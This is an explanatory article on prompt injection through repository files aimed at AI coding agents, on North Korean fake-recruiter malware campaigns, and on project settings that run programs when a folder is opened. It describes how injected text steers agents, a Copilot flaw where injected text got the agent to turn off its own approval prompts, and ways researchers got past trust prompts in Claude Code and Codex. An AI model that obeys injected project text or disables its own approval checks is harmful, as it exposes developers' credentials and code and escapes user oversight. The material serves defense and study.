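# Prompt injection through repository content and the risk of opening untrusted code sent by fake recruiters

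## What a cloned repository, a coding agent and a prompt injection are

Prompt injection through repository content is an attack on AI coding agents. An attacker writes text into a software project's files, and when a developer opens the project with an agent, the agent's language model treats that text as an instruction. The attack depends on developers opening projects by people they do not know, which they routinely do when they try out open-source libraries, review strangers' contributions or take coding tests for employers they have never met. Fake recruiters exploit these coding tests. A malicious project can also harm a developer who does not use AI, because some project files start programs automatically.

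### What the folder contains

A repository is a project folder, usually with a recorded history of its changes. Most developers keep that history with Git, a free version-control program. Besides source code, a repository often contains a README file, which introduces the project and explains how to install it. A manifest lists the outside packages that the project needs, and it can name scripts for the package manager to run during installation. Other files hold settings for the editor, the test runner and sometimes the coding agent. Many projects now also include an instruction file to guide coding agents. AGENTS.md is one shared format for these files, described on its website as a README for agents. According to the site, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it.

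The history sits in a subfolder named .git, which, according to the Git manual, contains a compressed database of everything the project has ever held and pointers to its branches and tags. The subfolder can also hold local settings and hooks, which are commands that Git runs automatically at set moments, such as just before it records a change.

A clone and an archive differ in what they carry over from this subfolder. To clone a repository is to copy it from a server with Git, which transfers the files and the history but not the sender's local settings and hooks. The manual therefore calls it "generally safe" to clone an untrusted repository and look through its log. A zip file of the same folder can include the sender's whole .git subfolder, and the next ordinary Git command in the unpacked folder may run the sender's commands. Git's check against working in a folder that belongs to another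 user of the machine doesn't prevent this, since whoever unpacks an archive owns the result. NVD's *CVE-2024-32465*, a 2024 entry on a Git flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same warning and advises against using Git at all in repositories that came as archives from untrusted sources.

Cloning gives only narrow protection, though. The clone still contains every file the author committed, including the install scripts, the editor settings and the instruction file. The manual's reassurance covers copying and inspecting a project. Installing it, opening it in an editor and starting an agent in it carry different risks.

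### What a coding agent does, step by step

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands to carry out a developer's task. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, which developers call the harness, acts on the files and runs the commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence of steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way.

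When the developer types a request, such as to get a project running, the harness has already prepared a good deal of text to go in front of it: general instructions from the agent's maker, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without asking, and notes on the current folder. This text can also include files from the project. Anthropic's *Context window* lists the instruction file CLAUDE.md among the things that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, loads before the user types anything, and an AGENTS.md file can load in its place. If a stranger wrote that file, their text may reach the model before the developer's request.

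The harness sends all this to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening the README or running a command. If the request is to run a command, a person or another model checks the command first, a step called command approval. The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the text so far and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

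How much of this the developer sees depends on the approval mode. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. But according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive sessions in current versions start in "auto" mode, where a second model, a classifier, checks most of the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky, without asking the developer. A developer who keeps this default may not be asked to approve anything between making a request and getting the result. Meanwhile, the agent can run any command the developer could type at the terminal.

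### One window for everything

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. The term also refers to the text inside the window, a single sequence that includes the developer's request, the maker's instructions, the README, comments in the source code and error messages from a failed test. The harness adds each new piece of text to the end of this sequence, so a sentence the agent read at its third step is normally still there at its thirtieth, unless the harness has since compressed the conversation into a summary.

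Harnesses label each piece of text with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarised several vendors' documents on this as a ranking in which the provider's system prompt has full authority, the user's message has medium authority, and tool outputs, retrieved documents and uploaded files have none. If models always followed that ranking, an agent could use information from a README but would never obey instructions in it.

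A language model has no built-in separation between data and instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers learned to stop this by sending the command and the field's contents separately, so that the database engine can never read the contents as a command. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and any distinction it makes between data and instructions comes only from training.

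In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for that line in models' internal activations. They wrapped identical neutral passages in different role labels and trained classifiers on the resulting activations, so the classifiers could learn only the labels' effect. They then tested text written in a user's style but labeled as tool output. In three of the models, the classifier put the probability that this was user text at roughly 79 to 88 percent, so the text's style had largely overridden its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

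That is good evidence for a mechanism, but the method needs access to a model's activations, so applying the result to closed commercial models is an inference. Models also do not obey everything they read. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake user command in a web page, five of the six models they tested complied in at most 2 percent of trials. Models tend to separate data from instructions, but nothing in them guarantees that separation, and an attacker can work against it.

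### What prompt injection is

A prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its writer has no authority over the agent. It is direct when the attacker types it to the system as a user, and indirect when the agent reads it in other material, such as a file or a command's output. The general term dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind, when most people assumed that attackers would prompt a model directly. The paper demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and on code-completion engines, and named code repositories as a possible carrier.

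Damianakis and Psounis define indirect injection more formally. A model receives a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the outside data. An indirect injection is text that an attacker places in part of d so that the model treats it as highly authoritative and gives a response that violates the rules in s or the original intent of u.

Whether text counts as a prompt injection depends on its author's authority, which can be hard to determine in a repository. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) observes that a web page's author is entitled to decide what the page contains but not to redefine a visitor's task. The same should hold for a repository's author. But a developer who asks an agent to install a project by its README has given the README some authority, at least over installation. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Told Me to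 Do It* that this is the difficulty, because following setup instructions is the agent's job and a malicious step can look like any other. Instruction files make the distinction harder still, because the same line can be proper guidance in a team's own repository and have no authority in a stranger's. Deciding whether a passage is an injection therefore requires knowing who wrote it and what the developer asked for, as well as what it says.

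Security engineers handle such problems with trust boundaries, where material from a less trusted source must be checked or restricted before it can have effects. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, name several that a coding agent should keep, including that the user's instructions outrank outside content and that tool responses count as data. Both boundaries would have to separate text within the context window, where nothing enforces them. Ordinary software can enforce a boundary only outside the model, for instance where a command awaits approval or where a running program tries to reach the network.

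### Malware, jailbreaks and software flaws

Malware is a program that does harm when a computer executes it. Injected text is prose that has no effect in a text editor. It takes effect only if a model follows it and the harness carries out the resulting command. Greshake and colleagues argued that having a model process untrusted text is analogous to executing arbitrary code. The analogy fairly describes the possible damage, since an injected line can lead an agent to download and start ordinary malware. It is less accurate about the mechanism, because a model, unlike a processor, may ignore an instruction.

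A jailbreak is an attempt to bypass a model's safety training and get content that its maker trained it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the requested action may be ordinary, such as uploading a file or installing a package, which agents do every day. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can therefore still follow an injected instruction that doesn't look dangerous.

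A software vulnerability is a defect in a particular program, and the program's maker can usually correct it, as an update did for the Git flaw mentioned above. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever get a fix of that kind. He proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can steer into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that severity grows with the authority the agent has at that moment. Vulnerabilities and prompt injection often occur together. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot through which injected text could get the agent to turn off its own requests for approval. Microsoft's August 2025 patch protected that setting but did not make the model harder to confuse.

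Maloyan and Namiot list several things an attacker can steal from a developer's machine: source code, credentials, API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services) and environment variables (values that programs read at start-up, which often include such keys). They also count planting a backdoor in the developer's code among the attacker's aims. The harm can extend beyond that machine, since a stolen credential may give access to an employer's servers and a backdoor may reach everyone who installs the developer's software.

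### One take-home test, three readers

For example, a job candidate might receive a link to the code for a small web shop and have two days to fix its checkout page. The folder contains source code, tests, a README, a manifest with an install script, editor settings and an AGENTS.md file.

The candidate reads the README, skims the code and types the install command, which fetches the packages and runs the install script. The candidate probably never looks at the editor settings. Nothing on the screen has any effect until the candidate acts on it, and the candidate might well ask the recruiter about a strange request in the README.

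The editor displays the README without interpreting what it says, but it does act on the settings. If they define a task that should run when the folder opens, and the candidate has answered yes to the editor's trust prompt, the editor runs the task without checking whether it should.

The agent's harness may apply settings from the project much as the editor does, including hooks for the agent and MCP servers, which are helper programs that give an agent extra tools. The agent's model reads the README, the AGENTS.md file and the code comments, and takes them into account when choosing commands. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its guidance on instruction files, where it says that the program enforces settings regardless of what the model decides, while a CLAUDE.md file shapes the model's behaviour without any guarantee.

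Project files can be sorted by whether their effect would still occur without the model. If it would, the file belongs with project configuration, meaning the settings that an editor, Git or an agent acts on without the model deciding anything. If it would not, the file works by influencing what the model decides. The install script and the tests run mechanically, but only after the candidate or the agent gives the command. According to the AGENTS.md website, agents will try to run the test commands listed in the file. An agent that follows an ordinary instruction to run the tests will therefore execute whatever code the stranger has put in them.

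## How fake recruiters get developers to open a project

The candidate who was asked to repair a web shop opened a stranger's code because the request came from a prospective employer. A recruitment lure is a fake job offer, interview or paid review that gives a developer a reason like this to open a project. The recruiter only has to get someone to open, install or run the project on a machine that holds something valuable. Microsoft has tracked one such campaign in its customers' networks and describes recruiter outreach, technical discussions, assignments and follow-ups, all staged to look like normal technical hiring.

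### First contact and borrowed identities

The first message usually comes through a channel where developers expect to hear from recruiters. Kudelski Security's *How DPRK's Contagious Interview Campaign Targets Developers* (2026) describes North Korean operators who posed as recruiters on LinkedIn, WhatsApp and Discord. MITRE ATT&CK's *Contagious Interview* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, adds Telegram, X, hiring websites and GitHub, where the operators also looked for targets. Sometimes the developer makes contact first by applying for a fake job, and so has less reason to question a recruiter's message. In *Inside Lazarus*, a report for the security company Expel, Hutchins (2026) found such openings on job boards for Web3, the blockchain software industry.

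The recruiter also needs an employer to represent, and the easiest way is to imitate a real company. Kudelski Security found a GitHub repository that impersonated a Swiss blockchain company, probably for use in fake interviews. Other operators invent a company. Hutchins found fake corporate websites with matching LinkedIn pages and leadership teams, whose portraits were AI-generated or stolen from social media. In one case the operators registered a legal entity in Mexico. Applicants sent their résumés through the company's website and received a reply from an official-looking company address.

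A sensible applicant who checks a front like this will usually conclude that it is a real company, because it has a website, staff with profiles, and a matching email domain. Hutchins suspects that these fronts succeed much more often than cold messages on LinkedIn, but gives no success rates. However, they are expensive to build, and one applicant who discovers the malware can expose the whole company.

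### The interview and the reason to open the code

A journalist from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, sat through one of these interviews on Zoom. The two interviewers did not seem to care that the candidate's LinkedIn profile described a journalist with no engineering background. One of them said a live coding exercise would show how the candidate approached real problems. The exercise contained a hidden program that copied passwords and cryptocurrency wallets once a candidate began working with the code.

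The people behind that operation had hired freelancers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Colombia and Bangladesh who did not know what they were part of. The freelancers conducted video interviews, kept track of candidates and answered questions from suspicious applicants. Their boss paid them in cryptocurrency, gave them scripts and never appeared on a call. A candidate watching for signs of deceit would probably see none in an interviewer who believes the job is real. Kudelski Security also reports that operators hired collaborators in Iran as interviewers. Indicator notes, however, that such go-betweens are still less common in these campaigns.

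A request to open code seems normal because real employers often set take-home projects for candidates to debug, extend or audit. Hutchins describes fake assessments of the same types. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a variant in which the target first received a harmless PDF. It contained generic programming questions, then linked to a "real project" on GitHub and asked the target to improve it. To fix or extend a program, a developer normally has to install and run it. An audit might need only reading, but most developers read code in an editor, where opening a trusted folder can be enough to start a program.

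A live interviewer can respond when a candidate hesitates. Kudelski Security partly reconstructed how this worked from the traces of several fake interviews. The interviewer first asked the candidate to install the project's dependencies. If the candidate refused, the interviewer suggested just opening the project in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a widely used editor. Either step could start the same malware, although opening the project sounded safer. MITRE ATT&CK records operators overcoming a stronger precaution by persuading victims to turn off Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and run the code directly on their machines.

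### Why a job seeker's caution fails

Fake recruiters ask developers to run code as a hiring assignment. Many developers would refuse to run an attachment from an unknown sender, but running a stranger's code is a normal part of applying for a job, so the request itself doesn't alert them to an attack.

The candidate also wants the approach to be real. Hutchins points to years of layoffs in the technology industry and argues that people who have sent hundreds of applications without a reply are likely to lower their guard when an offer comes. Microsoft also says that high motivation and time pressure lower suspicion and resistance. A deadline discourages precautions, because preparing an isolated machine takes time away from the test. The interviewer is also judging the candidate's competence, so someone who objects to a routine installation step may fear looking difficult or inexperienced.

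Employees who are quietly looking for another job have a reason not to report a suspicious assessment to their company's security team, as they could with a strange invoice. This secrecy probably helps the attacker too. Hutchins did find a few cases in which targets had opened the assessments on their work machines.

These explanations are plausible, but they are based on analysts' interpretations of incidents, not experiments with job seekers. Caution also sometimes works. Hutchins reports that several targets had an AI model audit the assessment before they ran it, found the hidden code and publicly exposed the recruiter's persona.

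### How the lure differs from phishing and from a poisoned package

MITRE ATT&CK classifies these approaches as spearphishing, meaning phishing aimed at chosen people, and the first message fits that description. But ordinary phishing typically relies on one quick mistake, such as typing a password into a fake login page, while a fake recruiter can spend days building trust before asking for anything risky. The link they send often leads to the real GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. Checking for a misspelled web address, which catches many phishing pages, doesn't help in that case because the deception is about who wrote the project and why they sent it.

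A fake recruiter chooses the victim and supplies a reason to install the code. Attackers who poison public packages do not need to talk to their victims. They publish a malicious library in a registry such as npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, or take over an existing one, and wait for developers or their tools to install it. The registry can stop new installations by removing the package, but a recruiter whose repository is removed by its host can send the victim another.

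According to MITRE ATT&CK, the operators behind the fake interviews have also made malicious npm packages for victims to install. The dangerous code may therefore be in a package that the take-home project lists as a dependency, and a candidate who reads only the project's own files will miss it.

### Contagious Interview and its many names

Most of these cases belong to Contagious Interview, an operation that governments and security companies attribute to North Korea. Microsoft dates it to at least December 2022, while MITRE ATT&CK gives 2023. The dates may differ partly because Microsoft uses the name for a campaign and MITRE uses it for a group of attackers. Greig (2026), in *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries*, mentions similar, earlier North Korean campaigns against job seekers in the defence industry from 2020.

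In September 2026, seven agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany published a joint advisory attributing the activity to a North Korean group they call WaterPlum. *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026) lists the agencies, which include Japan's National Police Agency, the FBI and two German intelligence services. Greig reports that they traced the campaign to a bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, part of the Central Committee of North Korea's ruling party.

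The advisory also connects WaterPlum to a second North Korean scheme, in which workers take remote technology jobs under false or stolen identities. Japanese officials broke up a "laptop farm", a place where an accomplice keeps employers' computers running so that someone abroad can operate them. WaterPlum's operators and the remote workers had used the same internet addresses to reach laptop farms or to apply for jobs at Japanese cryptocurrency companies. Independent investigators also linked the operation that Indicator studied to North Korea. Google's threat researchers found overlaps with a North Korean cluster they already followed, and Hutchins called the operation "almost certainly North Korean". The attribution of the campaign as a whole is therefore well supported, but a single malicious repository is harder to attribute because anyone can copy a published technique.

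These attackers have many names because each security company groups attacks by its own evidence, much of it private. MITRE ATT&CK lists six alternative names, including DeceptiveDevelopment and PurpleBravo. Another of the six, DEV#POPPER, is also the name of a piece of malware. CrowdStrike's name Famous Chollima covers both the malware teams and the fraudulent remote workers, and Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* treats Void Dokkaebi as another name for the same actor. Hutchins added the name HexagonalRodent for a group that he judges, with medium to high confidence, to be part of Famous Chollima. Figures published under different names may count some of the same victims, so adding them together would be a mistake.

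### Whom the operators target and what they take

Fake recruiters typically target software developers who work with cryptocurrency. Greig's summary of the advisory also lists web designers and other engineers as targets. Microsoft has recently seen attacks on developers at business software providers and at media and communications firms. The malware runs on Windows, macOS and Linux.

The malware searches for cryptocurrency wallet files and the secret phrases that unlock them, because cryptocurrency is the quickest thing to turn into money. Microsoft also lists password-manager data, API tokens, cloud credentials and signing keys, which developers use to prove that a program or update comes from them. Some of the malware records keystrokes, takes screenshots and watches the clipboard. The operators also collect identity documents. TechSpot's *Hackers use fake coding tests to infect 30,000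 devices* quotes the advisory's warning that North Korean remote workers can use the documents to impersonate the victims.

Employers are at risk even when the candidate uses a personal computer. According to Greig, the operators sometimes kept access to a victim's machine, hoping the victim would later be hired elsewhere and give them a way into the new company's systems. In the few cases Hutchins examined where targets opened the assessment at work, leading security products raised no alert until their vendors added rules for connections to the attackers' servers. The malware was written in JavaScript and Python, which developers' computers run all day.

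### How one victim infects others

Trend Micro describes two ways a developer who falls for the lure can pass the infection to people who have never spoken to a fake recruiter.

A victim can spread the malware unknowingly. The malicious editor settings are copied along when the victim uploads the project or reuses pieces of it elsewhere. If a colleague clones the result, opens it in VS Code and accepts the trust prompt, the malware starts again.

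In the second, the operators themselves use their remote access to the victim's computer to add malicious code to the victim's own repositories. They then rewrite the Git history so that the addition appears to be part of the victim's earlier work. The code runs on the machine of anyone who builds or runs the project, whichever editor they use. Trend Micro compares the process to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The pattern of spread is similar, but a network worm exploits software flaws, while each new infection here depends on a developer opening or running a project. That developer has more reason to trust the code than the first victim had, because it now comes from a colleague or a familiar open-source project.

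In late March 2026 Trend Micro searched public code-hosting platforms for traces of the campaign. It found:

- more than 750 repositories containing the malicious code that the operators insert into source files;
- 392 editor task files that download malware, and another 131 that launch malware disguised as a font or image in the project;
- at least 101 repositories containing a copy of the tool that rewrites the history.

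The 101 copies are the clearest evidence of deliberate spreading. Trend Micro takes each one as a sign that the operators had live access to a developer's machine and chose to tamper with that person's repositories. The figure of 750 is harder to interpret because it includes both victims' repositories and ones the attackers created, and Trend Micro could not always tell them apart. It also counts repositories rather than victims, and one compromised developer may own several infected repositories. Trend Micro thinks the true extent is probably larger, because its search could not cover private repositories, projects that their owners had already cleaned, or copies on people's own machines.

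The results include repositories from two well-known organisations. At least five repositories belonging to DataStax, a database company, carried the malicious code between 31 January and 3 February 2026, and DataStax has since cleaned them. On 2 March, an attacker altered four repositories of Neutralinojs, an open-source framework for desktop applications, in one automated burst. The project had about 8,400 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 495 forks (copies that other developers make to work on). A group called OpenSourceMalware discovered the changes three days later. Trend Micro suspects that a contributor to each organisation had earlier fallen for a fake interview, but it could not confirm the sequence of events in either case.

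Hutchins describes a case with a closer link between the infected developer and the later attack. In March 2026, someone used a compromised editor extension called fast-draft to install malware that connected to a server Hutchins had already attributed to HexagonalRodent. On 9 March, nine days before the compromise became public, the group's malware had infected a person with the same full name as the extension's developer. Hutchins thinks the group may simply have searched its stolen credentials for access it could use. It was the first such attack he had seen from HexagonalRodent.

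### UNK_DeadDrop: the lure by email

In April and May 2026, different attackers skipped the interview. Naumaan and Rubio, researchers at the email security company Proofpoint, counted more than 250 emails sent over six weeks to people in almost 100 organisations. Proofpoint calls the activity UNK_DeadDrop. Most of the organisations were in the United States, and the main sectors were technology, education, business services and finance.

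The early emails impersonated real companies, including a pharmacy business and a mortgage servicer, and offered developer jobs that required a take-home assignment. In May the senders began asking developers to review open-source projects instead, saying that good fixes might lead to a job. Later messages asked developers to test a tool for financial software, or offered work on payments for AI agents. Review requests also reach developers who aren't looking for a job, and they appeal to a willingness to help other developers as well as to ambition.

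Naumaan and Rubio examined ten of the repositories, each from a different GitHub account. All ten came from about six versions of the same malware. They had realistic folder structures, working scripts and references to genuine technical standards, so a developer who judged them by how well they were made would have found little wrong.

Proofpoint considers the senders very likely aligned with North Korea but keeps them separate from Contagious Interview. The targets and the abuse of VS Code are similar, but the use of email, the servers and the malware differ. Naumaan and Rubio say it is possible, or even likely, that UNK_DeadDrop is a later stage of the same operation. They report figures for attempts but not how many recipients opened a project.

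### What the campaigns have earned

A misconfigured server gave Hutchins access to a database that HexagonalRodent apparently used to track its staff's performance. It listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 infected developers' systems, and its labels suggested that the group had as many as 31 operators in six teams. The wallets added in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million.

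That sum is the value of the wallets the group had identified, not an estimate of what it stole. The database contained no private keys, which a thief needs to move the money, and it marked many wallets as protected by separate hardware devices. The data do not support the statement in Greig's article that hackers "stole up to $12 million". Hutchins found it essentially impossible to work out the actual losses. He could confirm only that money from at least 13 of the wallets reached an address that North Korea is known to control. That address has received more than $1.1 million since 2023, some of it possibly from other operations.

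The joint advisory on WaterPlum counts many more infected devices than Hutchins does, but far fewer wallets. Greig reports at least 30,000 infected devices in 100 countries between December 2025 and July 2026, and the theft of funds or credentials from about 7,000 wallets. TechSpot puts the proceeds at $10.71 million or more. The advisory's wallet count is probably lower because Hutchins counted every wallet in the database, including those the group may never have been able to open.

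If the advisory's money and device figures cover the same period, the proceeds average roughly $360 per infected device. This fits Hutchins's description of HexagonalRodent as an opportunistic group that relies on volume and mostly robs individuals, whose computers are less well defended than those of a cryptocurrency exchange. The average excludes the value of stolen source code, identity documents and access to employers, which none of these reports quantifies.

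## Project files that run programs when a folder is opened

Some candidates in the fake interviews refused to install the project and only opened it in VS Code. The malware could still start, because a setting in the project made the editor run it. Settings like this name a program that the editor, Git, the package manager or the agent's harness runs on a routine event, such as opening the folder, beginning an agent session or recording a commit. The program runs without a language model reading the setting and deciding whether to act on it.

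### Why this is not prompt injection

These attacks use project settings to run programs, without persuading a model to do anything, but people often describe them in words that suit prompt injection. Blake (2026), *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, covers a flaw in the way agents start Git, although the headline suggests that someone talks the agents into misbehaving. The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse because the victim is using an AI agent, the attack arrives in a project folder, and the harmful setting may sit in the same subfolder as the agent's instruction file. Manifold Security, which published the flaw, located it "not in the model, or in anything new" but in the routine an agent runs at startup to work out where it is, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

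Training a model to ignore instructions in a README has no effect on a program that starts before the model has read anything. Command approval doesn't help either, because it covers only the commands that the model requests, and here the model has requested none. The agent's sandbox may not apply, since many harnesses confine the model's commands but not their own. Unlike prompt injection, however, these flaws can be fixed by the vendor, who can make the program ignore the setting or wait until the developer has trusted the folder. The vendor can then state which version contains the fix.

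Several targets of fake recruiters protected themselves by having an AI model audit the assessment before they ran it. This precaution is reasonable if the model only receives the files as text. If a developer starts an agent inside the folder to do the audit, the project files may run a program before the audit begins.

Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) quotes Daniel Imms, a member of the VS Code team, who pointed out that a malicious repository might contain nothing worse than a text file with a prompt injection in it. A search for dangerous settings would miss it, so confusing prompt injection with settings that run programs can make an unsafe repository look safe.

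### Install scripts and editor tasks

Install scripts are a borderline case, because a person or an agent must first run the install command. SafeDep's June 2026 article *Config Files That Run Code* lists npm, Composer and Bundler, the package managers for JavaScript, PHP and Ruby, among the tools whose configuration files can contain a shell command. When an agent installs a project, the manifest can add commands that the agent didn't choose. A developer who runs the install command in an ordinary terminal won't see an editor's trust prompt.

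Agents can make this step less visible. With Visual Studio Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* release, Microsoft began automatically approving an agent's npm commands if they run scripts listed in the project's manifest. The release notes give two reasons: the developer must already have trusted the folder to use an agent there, and VS Code protects the manifest from edits by the agent. That protection works well against injected text that tries to get an agent to rewrite the manifest, but it doesn't help when a stranger wrote the manifest, so the trust prompt is then the only safeguard of the two. Developers can turn automatic approval off.

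An editor task is a stored command, such as one that builds the project, and its author can set it to run when the folder opens. VS Code first asks whether the developer trusts the folder's authors. Jamf Threat Labs, a security research team, reported in January 2026 that attackers were using such tasks in repositories on GitHub and GitLab, often under the pretext of a job application. Once the victim granted trust, the editor ran the task, which on a Mac downloaded another program and kept it running even if the victim closed VS Code. Trend Micro's search for the Contagious Interview campaign found hundreds of task files that did something similar.

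Imms answered critics of the editor by arguing that the trust prompt is the protection and that these victims had clicked past it. A developer who declines enters Restricted Mode, where VS Code still displays the files but switches off tasks, debugging and some language features. Microsoft nevertheless changed the default in the release described in Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), released on 4 February, so that the editor runs automatic tasks only if the user turns them on. Accepting the trust prompt is therefore no longer enough to start a task in a current copy of VS Code with the default settings.

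That closes the route the recruiters were using, but only for people who update. Imms warned that a trusted folder can still cause code to run in other ways. Extensions also act on project files, and VS Code cannot determine in advance what each one will do. One of the 1.109 updates also opened a new route by introducing commands that run automatically during agent sessions.

### Hooks for coding agents

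Agent hooks are commands that a coding agent runs automatically at set points in its work. A developer might use one to format code after every edit, or to stop the agent from changing files that a live service depends on. Agents can read hooks from the project folder so that everyone on a team has the same ones. A stranger's project can therefore contain its own hooks, including one that runs when a session starts.

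In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point gave a test project a Claude Code session-start hook that opened the computer's calculator. Claude Code showed its trust prompt, which said that it might execute files "with your permission". The researchers clicked yes, expecting a second prompt before the hook ran, as there was for ordinary shell commands, but the calculator opened at once. An attacker could have used any other command, and the session would have looked normal.

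They reported this in July 2025, and by late August Anthropic had replaced the prompt with one that gives a stronger warning. The change did not add a separate approval for each hook.

OpenAI went further with Codex. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes the changes in three versions. Version 0.122.0 stopped Codex from loading hooks from projects that the user had not trusted. Version 0.129.0 recorded a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user had reviewed it. If someone later changes the definition, the hash no longer matches and Codex asks the user to review the hook again. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Hooks managed centrally by an organisation's administrators are exempt.

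The fingerprint covers only the hook's definition. If the definition says to run a script, changing the script does not change the definition, so Codex does not prompt the user again. Codex does still ask the user about a specific command. In August 2026, Datadog found no equivalent review in Claude Code.

VS Code's agent hooks, which Microsoft released as a preview, use the same format as Claude Code's, and the editor reads hook settings that a project has stored for Claude Code. Teams don't have to maintain two copies, but a hook written for one agent can also run in another, so a developer who doesn't use Claude Code still has reason to check its settings folder.

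Attackers have already used agent hooks in practice. Datadog cites three malicious npm packages that planted session-start hooks for Claude Code in the projects of developers who installed them. The hooks ran each time a developer reopened the project. Removing the package would not have removed the hook, which few people would think to look for.

The Miasma worm, which SafeDep analysed in June 2026, used agent hooks as one of several ways to run itself. In a single commit to an open-source project, the attackers added six files, five of which existed only to start the sixth. The sixth searched for credentials to cloud services, npm and GitHub, and uploaded what it found to public repositories that the attackers had created. Across the campaign, SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories and seven kinds of launcher, for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code, npm, Composer and Bundler. A developer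 could trigger the worm by using just one of those tools normally. Anyone who finds one launcher while cleaning up a repository therefore has reason to look for the others.

### MCP servers and environment settings

Some MCP servers are websites, but others are programs that the agent starts on the developer's own machine. A project's configuration can list these programs and the commands that start them. The agent starts them when the session begins, so a malicious server's code runs even if the model never uses its tools.

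Claude Code asked for approval before starting a project's servers, but Donenfeld and Vanunu found that the project's own files could bypass this step. Claude Code accepted two settings from those files that allowed servers to be approved automatically, a feature meant as a convenience for teams. In their test, the command ran and opened the calculator before they could read or answer the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025, within three weeks of the report, so that servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

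OpenAI had added a separate review to Codex that covered only hooks, so Datadog's researchers looked for another way to run code when a project was opened. They did it with a local MCP server declared in the project's configuration. Once they trusted the folder, Codex started the server before they typed a prompt or the model responded, and without asking them to approve the command.

Settings for environment variables are a less obvious danger. They look like plain values, but some determine where a program looks for other programs or what it loads first. Claude Code lets a project define such values for the session, and Datadog used one to make Claude Code's background checks run a program from the project instead of the real Git. This too happened after the trust prompt and before the first request. The researchers argue that no list of forbidden names could close the gap, since any program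 can give an environment variable its own meaning. VS Code's Restricted Mode addresses the same problem by not opening a terminal by default, because the shell might run code that depends on values in a project file.

Donenfeld and Vanunu's remaining finding also involved an environment setting, but this one started no program. It determines which server Claude Code sends its requests to. A project could set it to an attacker's server, and Claude Code sent several requests there before the user had answered the trust prompt, each with the user's API key in readable form. An attacker could run up fees with the key. The researchers showed that a stolen key also gave access to files colleagues had stored in the same workspace, which several keys can share in Anthropic's system. In December 2025, Anthropic changed Claude Code to send no requests until the user has trusted the folder.

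Two of Check Point's three findings took effect before the user had agreed to anything, while Datadog's two paths worked only after the user agreed. Anthropic treated those two Check Point findings as defects and fixed them before the researchers published. Datadog's article reports no fix for either of its paths. Datadog concludes that trusting a project amounts to running its setup script, and that unfamiliar projects belong in a disposable environment without valuable credentials.

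### A take-home test with prepared Git hooks

Git had hooks long before coding agents did. It runs them on events such as a commit, a push (sending changes to a server) or a checkout (switching to another version of the files), without showing a trust prompt first. Its main protection is that cloning a repository doesn't copy the sender's hooks.

*The malware was not in the app it was in githooks*, an account on the networking site Peerlist by early July 2026, describes a way round this. The writer was looking for a first job when a recruiter got in touch on LinkedIn and sent a take-home test. The project was a web front end for cryptocurrency trading that looked like a real product and had working connections to well-known services. It came as a package on Dropbox instead of a link to a repository.

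The candidate was told to create a branch, add a file with a review of the code, push the project to GitHub and send back the address. None of this involved running the application, so a cautious candidate might have thought the task harmless.

Before following any of the instructions, the writer checked the manifest's scripts, which showed no obvious tricks, and then looked inside the .git folder and found three hooks, for checkouts, commits and pushes. Each would download something from a fixed internet address and run it in the background. The candidate's instructions would have triggered all three, because switching to a new branch is a checkout, adding the review means a commit, and returning the project requires a push. The writer stopped there and reports that the recruiter then blocked them.

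This is one person's account, and it does not establish who the recruiter was. It also doesn't show what the hooks would have installed, because the writer never ran them. But it fits a pattern that others have seen. OpenSourceMalware's *Lazarus Group uses git hooks to hide malware* describes the Contagious Interview operators moving their malware's starting point into a hook that runs just before a commit, and predicts that they will try any other place where a developer's tools run scripts automatically.

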